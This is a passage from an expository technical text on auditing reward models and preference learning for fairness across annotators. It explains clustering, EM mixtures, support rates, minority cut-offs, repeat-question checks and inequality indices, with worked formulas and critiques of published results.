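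Holstege and colleagues could connect the groups to migration background only because the national statistics office supplied totals for each combination of attributes. Without these totals, an auditor would have learned that vocational students living near their parents got high scores, but people who know the law and Dutch society would have had to work out what that meant. The researchers recommend using the tool to start such a discussion, since it can't establish discrimination by itself.

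The groups a search finds may mean nothing to their members. A weighted sum of 18 attributes can define a group that nobody would recognise or campaign for, and that no discrimination law mentions. Kearns and colleagues suggest keeping the family of groups simple, partly so that people can interpret the results. But a simple family can miss real problems. For example, a search limited to conditions joined by "and" can't find people who are either young southerners or old northerners as a single group, even though that group contains 140 of the 160 dissenters. A developer who found it could ask its members what they disliked about the model's answers, even if they had never thought of themselves as a group.

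## Grouping people by clustering their judgments

A subgroup search can use only recorded attributes, so it would miss the 160 dissenters among the 400 users if they had no age, region or other recorded trait in common. A clustering algorithm groups users by their judgments and needs no demographic information. But someone still has to choose a similarity measure and the number of clusters, and either choice can change which group looks badly served.

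### Mixtures of preference types

A mixture model assumes that people come in a few types, each with its own Bradley-Terry reward model. Nobody knows in advance who belongs to which type or what each type likes. Expectation-maximisation (EM) estimates both by going back and forth between them. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, apply it to language models in a method called EM-DPO:

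1. Start with K types of equal size and a rough model of what each type prefers.
2. For each annotator, calculate how probable their choices would be under each type, and turn this into a probability of belonging to each type.
3. Set each type's size to the average of these probabilities, and retrain each type's model on everyone's comparisons, weighted by the probability that the annotator belongs to that type.
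4. Repeat the last two steps. Chidambaram and colleagues ran five rounds.

The formula for the second step is

P(annotator i is type k) = η(k) × L(i, k) / sum over all types j of η(j) × L(i, j),

where η(k) is the current size of type k, and L(i, k) is the probability of all of annotator i's choices under type k, multiplied together.

Suppose 60% of people are of a type that picks short answers 80% of the time, and 40% are of a type that picks them 30% of the time. An annotator picks the short answer in three of four comparisons. Those choices have a probability of 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.102 under the first type and 0.3³ × 0.7 = 0.019 under the second. Weighting these probabilities by each type's share of people gives an 89% probability that the annotator belongs to the first type. In the next round, the annotator's comparisons have a weight of 0.89 in fitting the first type's model and 0.11 in fitting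 the second's. Chakraborty and colleagues instead put each person entirely in one cluster before training a policy for the worst-off cluster.

EM-DPO retrains a copy of the language model for each type of annotator instead of training separate reward models. An answer's score depends on how much more likely the retrained copy is to write it than the original was. The method produces K chatbots, one per type, and estimates the probability that each annotator belongs to each type.

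### What a choice between two answers can't reveal

A developer should know whether the data could reveal preference types before trusting the ones found. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) calls a model identifiable if the exact choice probabilities would determine its parameters, leaving aside limits on data and computing power. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that preference types are not identifiable if each annotator makes only one choice between two answers.

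The proof uses two types with exactly opposite tastes. If half of the annotators like long answers and the other half dislike them just as strongly, their preferences cancel out and each answer wins 50% of comparisons. A population that didn't care about length would produce the same data, however many people took part.

Adding a third option can reveal the difference between the two populations. Suppose the answers are short, medium and long, and each step in length raises an answer's score by 2 for one half of the population and lowers it by 2 for the other. Indifferent people would choose each answer a third of the time. The divided population would choose the medium answer only 12% of the time, and the short and long ones 44% each. Citing a theorem from econometrics, Chidambaram and colleagues show that one choice among three or more answers per person is enough to identify the whole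 distribution of preferences. The theorem assumes that rewards are a weighted sum of known features, that these features vary enough, and that what people see doesn't depend on their type.

The impossibility result matters most for datasets without annotator identifiers. If each person in the divided population compared a long answer with a medium one twice, 79% would make the same choice both times, compared with 50% in the indifferent population. Two comparisons per person would reveal the division in this example, and PRISM has about 41 per person. Learning one person's tastes in full takes many more comparisons than detecting the division, because the number of varied comparisons needed grows with the number of features in the reward model.

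Two other papers reach similar conclusions about anonymous data. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) shows that analysts can learn from anonymous comparisons which answer people prefer overall, but that no method can tell them why people disagree. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that analysts can't even learn from these comparisons which answer has the highest average reward across types.

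Chidambaram and colleagues tested the effect of a third option on simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each user chose once between phrases such as "act wild and crazy". The table shows accuracy for each personality.

| Method | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% | 15.4 points |
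| EM, two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% | 13.6 points |
| EM, three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% | 5.0 points |
| Separate models, true personalities known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% | 6.3 points |

The third option helped the two opposed personalities, but their scores remained about 18 points below those of models trained with the true labels and more data. The scores are also optimistic estimates of performance in deployment, because each personality's score comes from whichever model in the set suits it best. A real system would have to work out which model to give each user.

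Clustering made less difference in a second experiment, where each user gave more answers. In that experiment, 1,500 simulated people from four countries each answered 32 survey questions. Across the countries, accuracy ranged from 71% to 77% with EM, 70% to 77% with k-means, and 68% to 75% with a single model for everyone.

### k-means on annotator features

K-means, the other method in that comparison, is simpler. The analyst represents each person as a list of numbers and picks the number of clusters, k. The algorithm places k centres, assigns everyone to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until nobody changes cluster.

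Which people count as similar depends on the numbers used to describe them. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) grouped 115 frequent users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, by their writing style. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) uses how often each pair of annotators gives the same label, which requires them to judge some of the same items. These two measures might group the same people differently.

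Analysts often choose k with the silhouette score. For each person,

silhouette = (b − a) / the larger of a and b,

where a is the average distance to members of the person's own cluster, and b is the average distance to members of the nearest other cluster. An average near 1 means that the clusters are compact and far apart, and one near 0 means that they run into each other.

In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) used k-means to make reward models fairer. They simulated 60 raters who made 971 comparisons in total. Twenty preferred concise answers, 20 detailed ones and 20 technical ones. Each rater's features were a measure of the length of the answers they preferred and the average of those answers' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). They sorted the raters into three clusters and trained a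 separate reward model on each, a method they call PA-RLHF.

| Group | One reward model | One per cluster |
|---|---|---|
| First "minority" | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| "Majority" | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Second "minority" | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| Everyone | 46.9% | 67.9% |
| Accuracy gap | 15.9 points | 9.6 points |

Gopinadh and colleagues conclude that ordinary RLHF lets majorities dominate and that separate reward models reduce the unfairness. But each of the three groups had 20 raters, so there was no majority. The published averages suggest that the "majority" was the smallest group in the training data. These averages are consistent with a test set of six raters from that group, five from another and four from the third, which would leave 14, 15 and 16 for training.

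The baseline, a single reward model, was also very weak. Its accuracy was 46.9%, slightly worse than a coin toss, so part of the 21-point improvement may come from comparing PA-RLHF with a model that had learned nothing useful.

The experiment also doesn't show that the gap shrank. The test set contained a quarter of the raters, with about 80 comparisons per group. If the three groups had equal true accuracy, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 9 points. The remaining gap of 9.6 points may therefore be entirely noise, and the original gap of 15.9 points isn't clearly more than noise either. The group with the highest accuracy before the change had the lowest afterwards, so anyone who took both results at face value would then have to help the "majority" instead.

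The clusters matched the true groups only roughly. The adjusted Rand index, which is 0 on average for random groupings and 1 for identical ones, was 0.443. The average silhouette, which is close to 1 when clusters are well separated, was 0.199, even though the simulation was designed with three distinct types. Real annotators may be harder to separate.

### Clusters with descriptions

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) describes people in words instead of numbers. One language model reads some of a person's ratings and writes a value profile, a short text about the values that might explain those ratings. A second model, the decoder, reads the profile and predicts the person's other ratings.

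To compare profiles with other descriptions of a person, they measure usable information:

usable information = average loss without the description − average loss with it,

where the loss for each rating is −log of the probability that the decoder gave it. Suppose the decoder gives each actual rating a probability of 50% when it knows nothing about the person, and 60% when it has a description. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.51, so the description contains 0.18 units of usable information. Sorensen and colleagues train a separate decoder for each kind of description and test it on people who weren't in the training data.

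They applied this measure to six datasets. The last column compares clusters, which the same method can also produce, with all the example ratings available for each person.

| Dataset | What people judged | Raters | Ratings | Usable information kept by clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | Political and social questions | 10,000 | 731,000 | 51% with two clusters |
| DICES | Safety of chatbot conversations | 160 | 65,000 | 60% with two clusters |
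| Hate speech | Online comments | 864 | 37,000 | At least 20% |
| ValuePrism | Morality of actions | 4,500 | 199,000 | At least 20% |
| Habermas-Likert | British political questions | 259 | 3,100 | Too noisy to compare |
| PRISM | Chatbot answers | 1,400 | 8,000 | Too noisy to compare |

The ValuePrism "raters" are not people. Each is a value, right or duty, and its ratings show how it bears on different actions.

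Example ratings were the most informative description of a person. Value profiles kept more than 70% of that information on the four large datasets. Demographics alone provided little information, except on OpinionQA, where people's politics predicted their answers well. The weak results for demographics agree with the experiments by Orlikowski and colleagues on toxicity ratings. Combining demographics with profiles generally gave the best predictions, so demographics can be useful even where they are weak alone.

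Sorensen and colleagues turn profiles into clusters as follows:

1. Take 100 profiles at random as candidates.
2. Use the decoder to calculate how well each candidate predicts each person's ratings.
3. Choose a few candidates, such as two or eight, and assign each person to the one that predicts them best.
4. Replace one chosen profile at a time with whichever candidate most reduces the total loss, until no replacement helps.

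This works like k-means but uses prediction error instead of distance. People in a cluster don't need to have rated any of the same items.

On DICES and OpinionQA, eight clusters predicted ratings about as well as a separate profile for every person. Clusters also predicted ratings better than the most predictive single demographic attribute on the three large datasets where the comparison was possible. Two clusters did better than country on DICES, and four did better than political ideology on OpinionQA and religiosity on the hate speech data.

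Clusters can match demographic groups closely or hardly at all. On OpinionQA, one cluster consisted mostly of self-described liberals and another almost entirely of conservatives, although the algorithm had no access to their politics. An audit by ideology would probably find much the same gaps as an audit by cluster. On DICES, the four clusters differed mainly in how sensitive people were to toxic language, and all the recorded demographic categories were spread almost evenly across them. A model that suited tolerant raters better than sensitive ones could then look fair in every demographic audit. However, Homan and colleagues found that South Asian annotators in DICES gave much stricter ratings than White ones on average, so the clusters may be less evenly mixed than they look.

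These results are about predicting people's ratings, and Sorensen and colleagues leave the question of whom profiles represent badly to future work. The evidence for preference learning is also indirect, because PRISM is the only one of the six datasets in which people chose between chatbot answers, and it was too small for firm conclusions.

### How many clusters to look for

K-means always returns the number of clusters the analyst asks for, even if the data has no clusters. In *You Are What You Annotate*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found separate clusters of annotators in a text-sentiment dataset, and chose five clusters by looking at a plot. In a dataset of tweets about elections, Covid-19 and Black Lives Matter, the annotators formed a continuous spectrum instead. Dividing a spectrum into groups is partly arbitrary, but it can still be useful.

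In *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2026) show how much can depend on this choice. They clustered 348 people who had labelled English tweets as sexist or not, and 390 who had done the same for Spanish tweets. The clustering used how often each person labelled a tweet sexist, how often they agreed with the majority, and the entropy of their labels, which is highest for someone who labels half the tweets sexist.

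For English, the silhouette score was highest with three clusters, whose members said yes to an average of 22%, 44% and 64% of tweets. For Spanish, it was highest with two clusters, at 0.465 compared with 0.349 for three, but Mohammadi and colleagues used three. With two, one cluster included people who said yes to as few as 7% of tweets and others who said yes to as many as 89%. With three, the averages were 27%, 47% and 68%, similar to the English ones. Four clusters scored slightly higher than three, at 0.355, but two of the four had almost the same average.

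Their choice is reasonable because they wanted to train one model to imitate each cluster, and no single model can imitate both people who say yes to 7% of tweets and people who say yes to 89%. But a reader who saw only the final clusters might conclude that the Spanish annotators naturally divide into lenient, moderate and strict groups, even though the statistical criterion supported a different clustering.

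Using too few clusters can also hide an unfair model. Suppose a classifier labels about half of all tweets positive, which makes it too strict for lenient annotators and too lenient for strict ones. With three clusters, an auditor would see two badly served groups that need opposite corrections. With two, the lenient and strict annotators might be grouped together. The classifier's opposite errors would then cancel out, and its average strictness could look right for that cluster.

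More clusters aren't always better. Chidambaram and colleagues chose the number of types by checking how strongly the resulting models favoured the right answers on separate validation data. This method selected four types for the simulated personalities, although there were only three. Accuracy showed no clear trend as the number of types increased.

No criterion settles how many clusters, k, to use, so an auditor can report the gap and the worst-served group for several values of k. If the same people are badly served each time, the conclusion doesn't depend on the choice of k.

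### A fairness ranking that depends on the measure

In *Are you sure?*, Urbinati, Lai and colleagues (2025) used four clusters to compare them with four demographic groups: white men, white women, non-white men and non-white women. They tested 11 models on two datasets of hate speech labels.

For each label, the researchers calculated how much worse the model's probabilities fitted the annotator's choice than the majority's choice. They treated this difference as a measure of the model's uncertainty about the annotator. They then summarised each annotator by how often the difference fell into each of 40 ranges, and clustered these summaries with k-means. They took large demographic differences between the clusters as a sign that the model was unfair.

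Urbinati and colleagues report that MuRIL had the lowest uncertainty of all 11 models on both datasets but also the most demographically uneven clusters. It was among the weaker models by F1 score, a standard measure of classification performance. A model trained to detect hate speech against refugees had the highest F1 score on both datasets.

Urbinati and colleagues found no significant relationship between F1 and uncertainty, but with 11 models, a test would usually miss anything but a strong correlation. A bigger problem is that the clusters come from each model's own fit to the annotators, so the demographic measure compares models under 11 different groupings of the same people. Part of the difference between models may come from how k-means happened to divide the annotators.

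### Clusters built from the test data

If an auditor clusters people using the same judgments that test the model, the results can show a gap between groups where none exists, as in the earlier example of users sorted by their measured accuracy. Sorting people by their choices can have the same effect. If everyone has a 70% chance of picking the shorter answer and the model always predicts the shorter one, a cluster of people who picked it more often by chance will look better served.

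Sorensen and colleagues avoid this by using one part of each person's ratings to write the profile and assign the cluster, and the other part to measure prediction error. Gopinadh and colleagues also test PA-RLHF's reward models on new raters, but they derive a rater's features from the answers that rater preferred, and they don't describe setting aside any of a test rater's comparisons. Mohammadi and colleagues excluded features based on the content of tweets, partly because these would make their evaluation more circular. But they clustered all annotators before choosing the test set, so a test annotator's cluster still depends partly on the labels used for testing.

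Another solution is to build the clusters from different information. For *That is Unacceptable* (2025), Lo, Araque and colleagues gave 57 annotators a questionnaire about their moral views before they judged YouTube comments about celebrities in controversies. The researchers used three statistical criteria to settle on two clusters, of 41 and 16 people. People in the smaller cluster put more weight on loyalty, authority and purity. The clusters had little relation to gender or age.

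This removes the circularity, but the clusters may then be less informative about the judgments. On a four-point scale of how unacceptable the comments were, both clusters averaged 2.03. They differed somewhat on individual celebrities. Comments about Ellen DeGeneres, for example, averaged 2.05 in one cluster and 2.27 in the other.

Holding comparisons back also leaves fewer for clustering, so the algorithm puts more people in the wrong group, which makes the measured gap too small. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026), which studies the explanations annotators give for their labels, finds that personal patterns become much clearer when it averages many annotations by the same person. A dataset with few comparisons per person may be too small to both find clusters and test a model on them.

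### Unstable clusters and groups nobody recognises

Even with plenty of people, clusters can change for reasons unrelated to their preferences. EM can find different types from different starting points, as Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge. Clusters also depend on which features are used. When Mohammadi and colleagues dropped the rate of yes answers and repeated the clustering with three clusters, the English groups stayed fairly similar (adjusted Rand index of 0.71), but the Spanish groups had little in common with the old ones (0.14). Label entropy can't replace the missing feature because it is the same for someone who says yes 20% of the time and someone who says yes 80%.

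People near a boundary can also switch clusters by chance. Each annotator in that study labelled about 57 tweets. If the boundary between the lenient and moderate Spanish clusters were at 37%, halfway between their averages, someone who would say yes to 33% of tweets in the long run would be put in the wrong cluster about a quarter of the time. An auditor can repeat the clustering with different starting points and random subsets of the data, then check whether the same people stay together. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* describes the stability of clusters across tasks and over time as an open question, because few studies follow the same people for long.

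Unstable clusters are especially awkward if a developer builds products around them. Mohammadi and colleagues found that models exaggerated their cluster's tendencies when trained only on its labels for examples where the clusters disagreed. Annotators in the most lenient English cluster labeled about 22% of tweets "yes", but their model did so for 1.5%. The strictest cluster's model labeled 95% "yes", compared with 64% for its annotators. The exaggeration mostly disappeared when the training data also included examples on which the clusters agreed.

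People usually can't tell which cluster they belong to, but readable descriptions help. In DICES, people in one of Sorensen and colleagues' clusters have a high tolerance for offensive language, while those in another react strongly to overt negativity. In PRISM, people in some clusters appreciate simplicity, while those in others prefer nuanced, comprehensive answers. A user could read such a description and object to it or ask for a different one.

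To check whether predictions reflect the content of the profiles they are based on, Sorensen and colleagues showed a language model two profiles and two sets of predictions and asked it to match them. The model matched them correctly in 80% to 96% of cases, depending on the dataset, with PRISM the lowest. This suggests that the decoder responds sensibly to the text, but it doesn't show that people recognise themselves in their profiles, which would require asking them.

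The descriptions can also be misleading. Several sets of values may explain the same ratings, and the model that writes the profile may choose the wrong one. A cluster's description starts as the profile of one randomly chosen person, so it may include opinions that other members don't share. Some people may not want a company to infer their values at all. Assigning them to a broad cluster reveals less about them than an individual profile would, but describes them less accurately.

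People with unusual preferences may not fit any cluster. K-means assigns them to the nearest centre, however far away it is. EM can even give them a high probability of belonging to a cluster that fits them poorly. If someone's choices have a probability of 0.001 under one cluster and 0.0001 under another of the same size, EM assigns them to the first with a probability of 91%, although neither cluster describes them well. A developer can look for such people by checking how well the best cluster predicts each person's choices, or by measuring how many others share their preferences.

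## Grouping people by how common their preferences are

People whose preferences fit no cluster can still be compared with everyone else by how common their preferences are. Zhao and colleagues measure this with a support rate, which is how often other people agree with a person's choices. They find that reward models are less accurate for people with low support. But a model that makes the same predictions for everyone will always show such a gap, and some real people may have low support only because they answered carelessly.

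### Counting agreement

For a person u,

support rate(u) = agreements with u's choices / (number of u's choices × number of other people).

For each comparison made by person u, every other person who would make the same choice counts as one agreement. Suppose five people choose between a short answer (S) and a long one (L) for each of four prompts.

| Person | Choices | Agreements | Support rate | Sides with the majority |
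|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | S, S, S, S | 10 of 16 | 63% | 100% |
| Ben | S, S, S, L | 7 of 16 | 44% | 75% |
| Cem | S, S, L, S | 9 of 16 | 56% | 75% |
| Dia | S, L, S, S | 9 of 16 | 56% | 75% |
| Eli | L, L, L, S | 5 of 16 | 31% | 25% |

Three of the other four people agree with Ana on the first prompt, two on the second, two on the third and three on the fourth, which makes 10 agreements out of a possible 16. Ben, Cem and Dia each disagree with the majority once, but Ben has fewer agreements than Cem or Dia because nobody else chose the long answer to the fourth prompt.

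The formula requires knowing what other people would choose on the same comparisons. These choices are easy to work out for the simulated users in PersonalLLM, whose weights can score any answer. The formula would also work where everyone judged the same items, as in the smaller DICES set. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so an analyst would have to predict what others would have chosen, and may be wrong. For the DSP data, Zhao and colleagues use a simpler measure, the share of users who prefer the same style, which is 60% for users who like academic answers and 5% for those who like literary ones.

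People with low support may have nothing else in common. For example, one may want every answer in verse while another wants a single blunt sentence. Support also depends on who else is in the data, so the same person could be in the minority on one chatbot and the majority on another.

### Where to draw the line

In PersonalLLM, Zhao and colleagues call the 15% of users with the lowest support rates the minority. A fixed share always produces a minority, even if everyone has nearly the same tastes, and it can split a real minority. In the earlier example, 160 of the 400 users are dissenters. A 15% cut-off would put 60 of them in the minority and leave the other 100 in the majority, shrinking the measured gap from 50 points to 35.

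*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead counts people as a minority if they side with the majority on fewer than half of their comparisons. One of eight simulated users based on PersonalLLM met this definition, siding with the majority 33% of the time. In P-SOUPS, a dataset of six simulated users with deliberately opposed tastes, each user sided with the majority on 51% to 59% of comparisons. None of them counted as a minority, although a single model would serve all six badly.

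Zhao and colleagues also report a measure that needs no cut-off. They fit a straight line,

user accuracy = constant + slope × support rate,

and treat a smaller slope as fairer. A slope of 0.77 means that users with 10 points more support have 7.7 points higher accuracy on average. The slope uses everyone's data but, like the accuracy gap, should be read together with accuracy itself.

### The gap that comes with a shared model

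The standard reward model that Zhao and colleagues tested makes the same predictions for everyone. On PersonalLLM, its accuracy was 57% for the minority and 88% for the majority. On DSP, it was 79% for the majority and 31% for the minority, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Some of this gap is built in. A model that always predicts the majority's choice is right about a person exactly when that person sides with the majority, so

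user accuracy = share of the person's comparisons on which they side with the majority.

In the table of five people, such a model is 100% accurate for Ana and 25% accurate for Eli. Its overall accuracy is 70%, and no other model that makes the same predictions for everyone could do better. Grouping people by how rarely others agree with them will then reveal an accuracy gap, because it picks out the people for whom the model has to be wrong.

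The built-in slope can be steep. Suppose that every comparison splits a large population into shares p and 1 − p, with p above one half, and that a person sides with the majority at rate m. Then

support rate = m × p + (1 − m) × (1 − p).

Each extra point of support therefore goes with 1 / (2p − 1) extra points of accuracy, or 2.5 points with a 70–30 split.

The built-in gap in the DSP simulation can be calculated from its design. Each user compares an answer in their favourite style with one in a style chosen at random from the other four. The best shared model would rank academic answers first, business answers second and the three rare styles last. It would be right every time for users who prefer the academic style and 75% of the time for those who prefer the business style. For users who prefer a rare style, it would be right 25% of the time on average, because it ranks their favourite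 below academic and business answers and above the other rare styles half the time. Accuracy would therefore be 93% for the majority and 25% for the minority, a gap of 68 percentage points.

The standard model's actual gap was 47 points rather than 68, mainly because the model often failed to pick the majority's favourite. If it had learned the pooled preferences better, it would have looked less fair.

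### What personalisation changes

A personalised model can predict different choices for different people on the same comparison, so its accuracy for a person no longer depends on how often that person agrees with the majority. On DSP, a perfect personalised model would score 100% for all five types. A gap that remains after personalisation is therefore better evidence that the model has learned rare preferences badly. The table shows three existing personalised methods (VPL, GPO and P-RLHF) and PAFO, which Zhao and colleagues propose.

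| Model | PersonalLLM: minority / majority | Slope | DSP: minority / majority | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 56.67% / 87.88% | 0.77 | 31.47% / 78.76% | 0.68 |
| VPL | 50.33% / 86.71% | 0.74 | 30.91% / 77.18% | 0.66 |
| GPO | 34.00% / 88.82% | 0.80 | 33.73% / 78.22% | 0.64 |
| P-RLHF | 70.33% / 89.29% | 0.52 | 69.67% / 78.40% | 0.24 |
| PAFO | 75.00% / 91.06% | 0.42 | 74.47% / 78.72% | 0.17 |

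VPL and GPO are designed to infer a user's tastes from examples of their choices, but here their predictions still mostly followed the majority. P-RLHF, from *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024), learns a representation of each user and adds it to the model's input. It closed more than half of the gap on DSP without special treatment of the minority.

PAFO builds on P-RLHF in four steps:

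1. Train a personalised reward model on everyone's comparisons. Most of these come from the majority, so this model serves as the majority's specialist.
2. Continue training a copy on the minority's comparisons alone, to get a minority specialist.
3. For each training comparison, let the specialist for that user's group score both answers, and turn its score difference into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula.
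4. Train a single model to match these probabilities as well as the users' actual choices. This kind of imitation is called distillation.

The final model needs a user's identity and some past choices, but not a group label. This is useful because a developer usually won't know whether a new user's preferences are rare.

PAFO raised the minority's accuracy over the standard model by 18 points on PersonalLLM and 43 on DSP. Most of that gain came from personalisation, since P-RLHF alone accounts for 14 of the 18 points and 38 of the 43. The specialists and distillation added just under 5 points on each dataset. That is 14 more correct predictions out of 300 on PersonalLLM, which could easily be luck, and 72 more out of 1,500 on DSP, which is less likely to be.

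Used alone, the minority specialist reached 86.67% accuracy for the minority on PersonalLLM and 82.73% on DSP, but the majority's accuracy fell to 74.47% and 49.41%. PAFO's distilled model kept only about a third of the specialist's gain over P-RLHF for the minority, but it lost none of P-RLHF's accuracy for the majority.

Zhao and colleagues also repeated the experiment, defining the minority as the lowest 10%, 15% or 20%. PAFO beat P-RLHF for both groups and overall at every cut-off, so its advantage doesn't depend on choosing 15%. The results don't establish who belongs in the minority, and all the users were simulated.

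Results for real people look less worrying. *P-GenRM* (2026) sorts PRISM participants into persona groups of very different sizes. Its reward model's accuracy was 65.2% with every group weighted equally and 65.3% with every comparison weighted equally. If the model served large groups much better than small ones, the second figure would be clearly higher. But a person with unusual tastes may fit none of these groups well, and an average over groups would not show that.

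### Rare opinions and few contributions

An annotator can also be in a minority by contributing little data. In *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023) tested both definitions on the same models, which predict how people label social media posts. They first defined the minority as the 25% of annotators who agreed least often with the majority label, and then as the 25% who had labelled the fewest posts.

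They compared three models. One learns only the majority label for each post, and another has a separate output layer for each annotator. Their own model, AART, learns a list of numbers for each annotator, adds it to the representation of the text, and uses one output layer for everyone. The table shows the disparity in accuracy between the minority and the other annotators, where 0 means equal accuracy.

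| Dataset | Minority | Majority label | Separate layers | AART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | Least agreement | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Offensive tweets | Fewest labels | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Irony | Least agreement | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Irony | Fewest labels | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Toxic tweets | Least agreement | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Toxic tweets | Fewest labels | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

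The majority-label model is the least fair on all three datasets when the minority consists of people who disagree with the majority, as the built-in gap predicts. When the minority is instead people who gave few labels, the ranking on offensive tweets reverses. The majority-label model becomes the fairest and the model with separate layers the least fair, because the layer for someone who gave few labels is trained on little data.

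Mokhberian and colleagues write that AART is more equitable than both alternatives under the second definition. That holds on average for irony and toxic tweets, though the irony differences are smaller than the variation between training runs. It doesn't hold for offensive tweets, where the majority-label model's disparity was half of AART's.

The people who appear to have rare preferences probably overlap with the people who gave few labels. Someone who labelled four posts can easily disagree with the majority on three of them by chance, while someone who labelled 400 is unlikely to disagree on 300 by chance. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) similarly finds that the annotators with the lowest estimated reliability were mainly those with very few labels. A developer may therefore need more data from a person who often disagrees with the majority before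 concluding that the person's opinions are rare.

### Rare preferences or careless answers

Mokhberian and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't separate genuine disagreement from noise. Support rates have the same limitation, since someone who clicks at random will also often disagree with others. If low support mostly reflects careless answers, extra training on the minority's comparisons would teach the model noise.

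Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many annotations don't express a stable preference. One PRISM participant rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They also studied the dataset from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were. When two prompts asked for the same thing in different words, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points on a 100-point scale.

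The paper claims that removing inconsistent raters changes the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts, but its detailed results show a smaller effect. The verdict changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) when only the more consistent half of raters voted, and for 11 prompts when only the less consistent half voted. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two, 28 out of 150.

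Even 11% may overstate the effect of inconsistency. The verdicts came from random samples of five raters, and the dataset deliberately contains many borderline prompts, so some verdicts would change no matter which half of the raters was used. A comparison with randomly chosen halves would show how many.

This test's measure of inconsistency is also doubtful, because it doesn't use repeated questions. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random prompts. A person who rates everything about self-harm at 90 therefore looks consistent, while someone who carefully distinguishes a question about prevention from a request for methods looks inconsistent. The "consistent" half also gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, so removing the other half may remove a more permissive view of harm instead of careless ratings.

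Filtering by agreement has the same problem. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested common filters on two datasets with known spammers, meaning people who had failed quality checks. The filters often removed people who genuinely disagreed. On the smaller DICES set, which had 19 spammers among 123 raters, the best filters helped only when they removed a small share of raters. On the other dataset, no filter classified raters more accurately than keeping everyone.

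Most spammers' answers looked like anyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat one answer. If 80% of the right answers are "no", a person who always clicks "no" is right 80% of the time. Careless people can therefore have high support. Conversely, *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (2024) had an expert review samples of minority labels and concluded that most expressed a defensible point of view. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because an expert can often think of a good reason for a label that someone chose by accident.

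Careful people with common tastes can also end up in the minority by chance, so the analyst should define the minority with one set of comparisons and test the model on another, as with clusters.

### What repeat questions can reveal

The most direct check is to show people some comparisons twice, with the positions of the two answers swapped. A careful annotator who follows their own taste 90% of the time will make the same choice twice in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of repeats, however unusual that taste is.

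| Annotator | Sides with the majority | Same choice on a swapped repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, always shares the majority's taste | 90% | 82% |
| Careful, shares it on a quarter of comparisons | 30% | 82% |
| Clicks at random | 50% | 50% |
| Always clicks the answer on the left | About 50% | 0% |

People who click at random have a support rate of about 50%, regardless of how other people split. A rate well below that, over enough comparisons, suggests that someone has different tastes or has misread the instructions. But if most people have 70% support, random clickers would fall in the lowest 15% alongside people with rare preferences.

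Repeats also show how accurate a model could possibly be, because no model can reliably predict choices that a person makes differently each time. If people make the same choice on a share R of repeats, and the two choices are independent, average accuracy can't exceed

1/2 + √((R − 1/2) / 2).

For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of chatbot answers again after three days. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time, which implies a ceiling of 80% on how accurately a model can predict their choices. Agreement was 74% when they had first rated one answer much better and 59% when they had rated it slightly better. With so few people, these figures are rough.

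Zhao and colleagues' simulated users always repeat their choices, so the ceiling on prediction accuracy is 100%, and 75% for the minority leaves plenty of room for improvement. For real people who change their choices as often as these ten, 75% would already be close to the ceiling. A developer who finds an accuracy gap between low-support users and others should therefore check whether their ceilings also differ.

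Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. Meeting both targets requires at least 190 comparisons per person, but PRISM has about 41. At that size, 15 repeats would make up more than a third of each participant's comparisons.

Careful people can also have a low repeat rate. Someone who likes two answers equally will often switch between them, and their choices should still count on comparisons where they have a clear preference. Fleisig and colleagues suggest adding other evidence, such as how long people took and whether they correctly answered questions with an obvious answer. Someone who reads carefully, gives the same unpopular answer twice and passes those checks probably does hold that preference.

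## Measuring and correcting person by person

Every grouping discussed so far depends on someone's decision about which people belong together. Some researchers try to avoid that decision by treating each person as a group of one. They measure how unevenly a model serves individuals, or correct its predictions one person at a time.

### Inequality indices for users

Gowaikar and colleagues adapt indices that economists use to study incomes. The simplest is the largest gap between any two users. The Gini coefficient uses the differences between all users:

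Gini = sum of |x(u) − x(v)| over all pairs of users / (2 × n² × mean of x),

where x(u) is user u's accuracy or error and n is the number of users. The sum counts each pair twice, once in each order.

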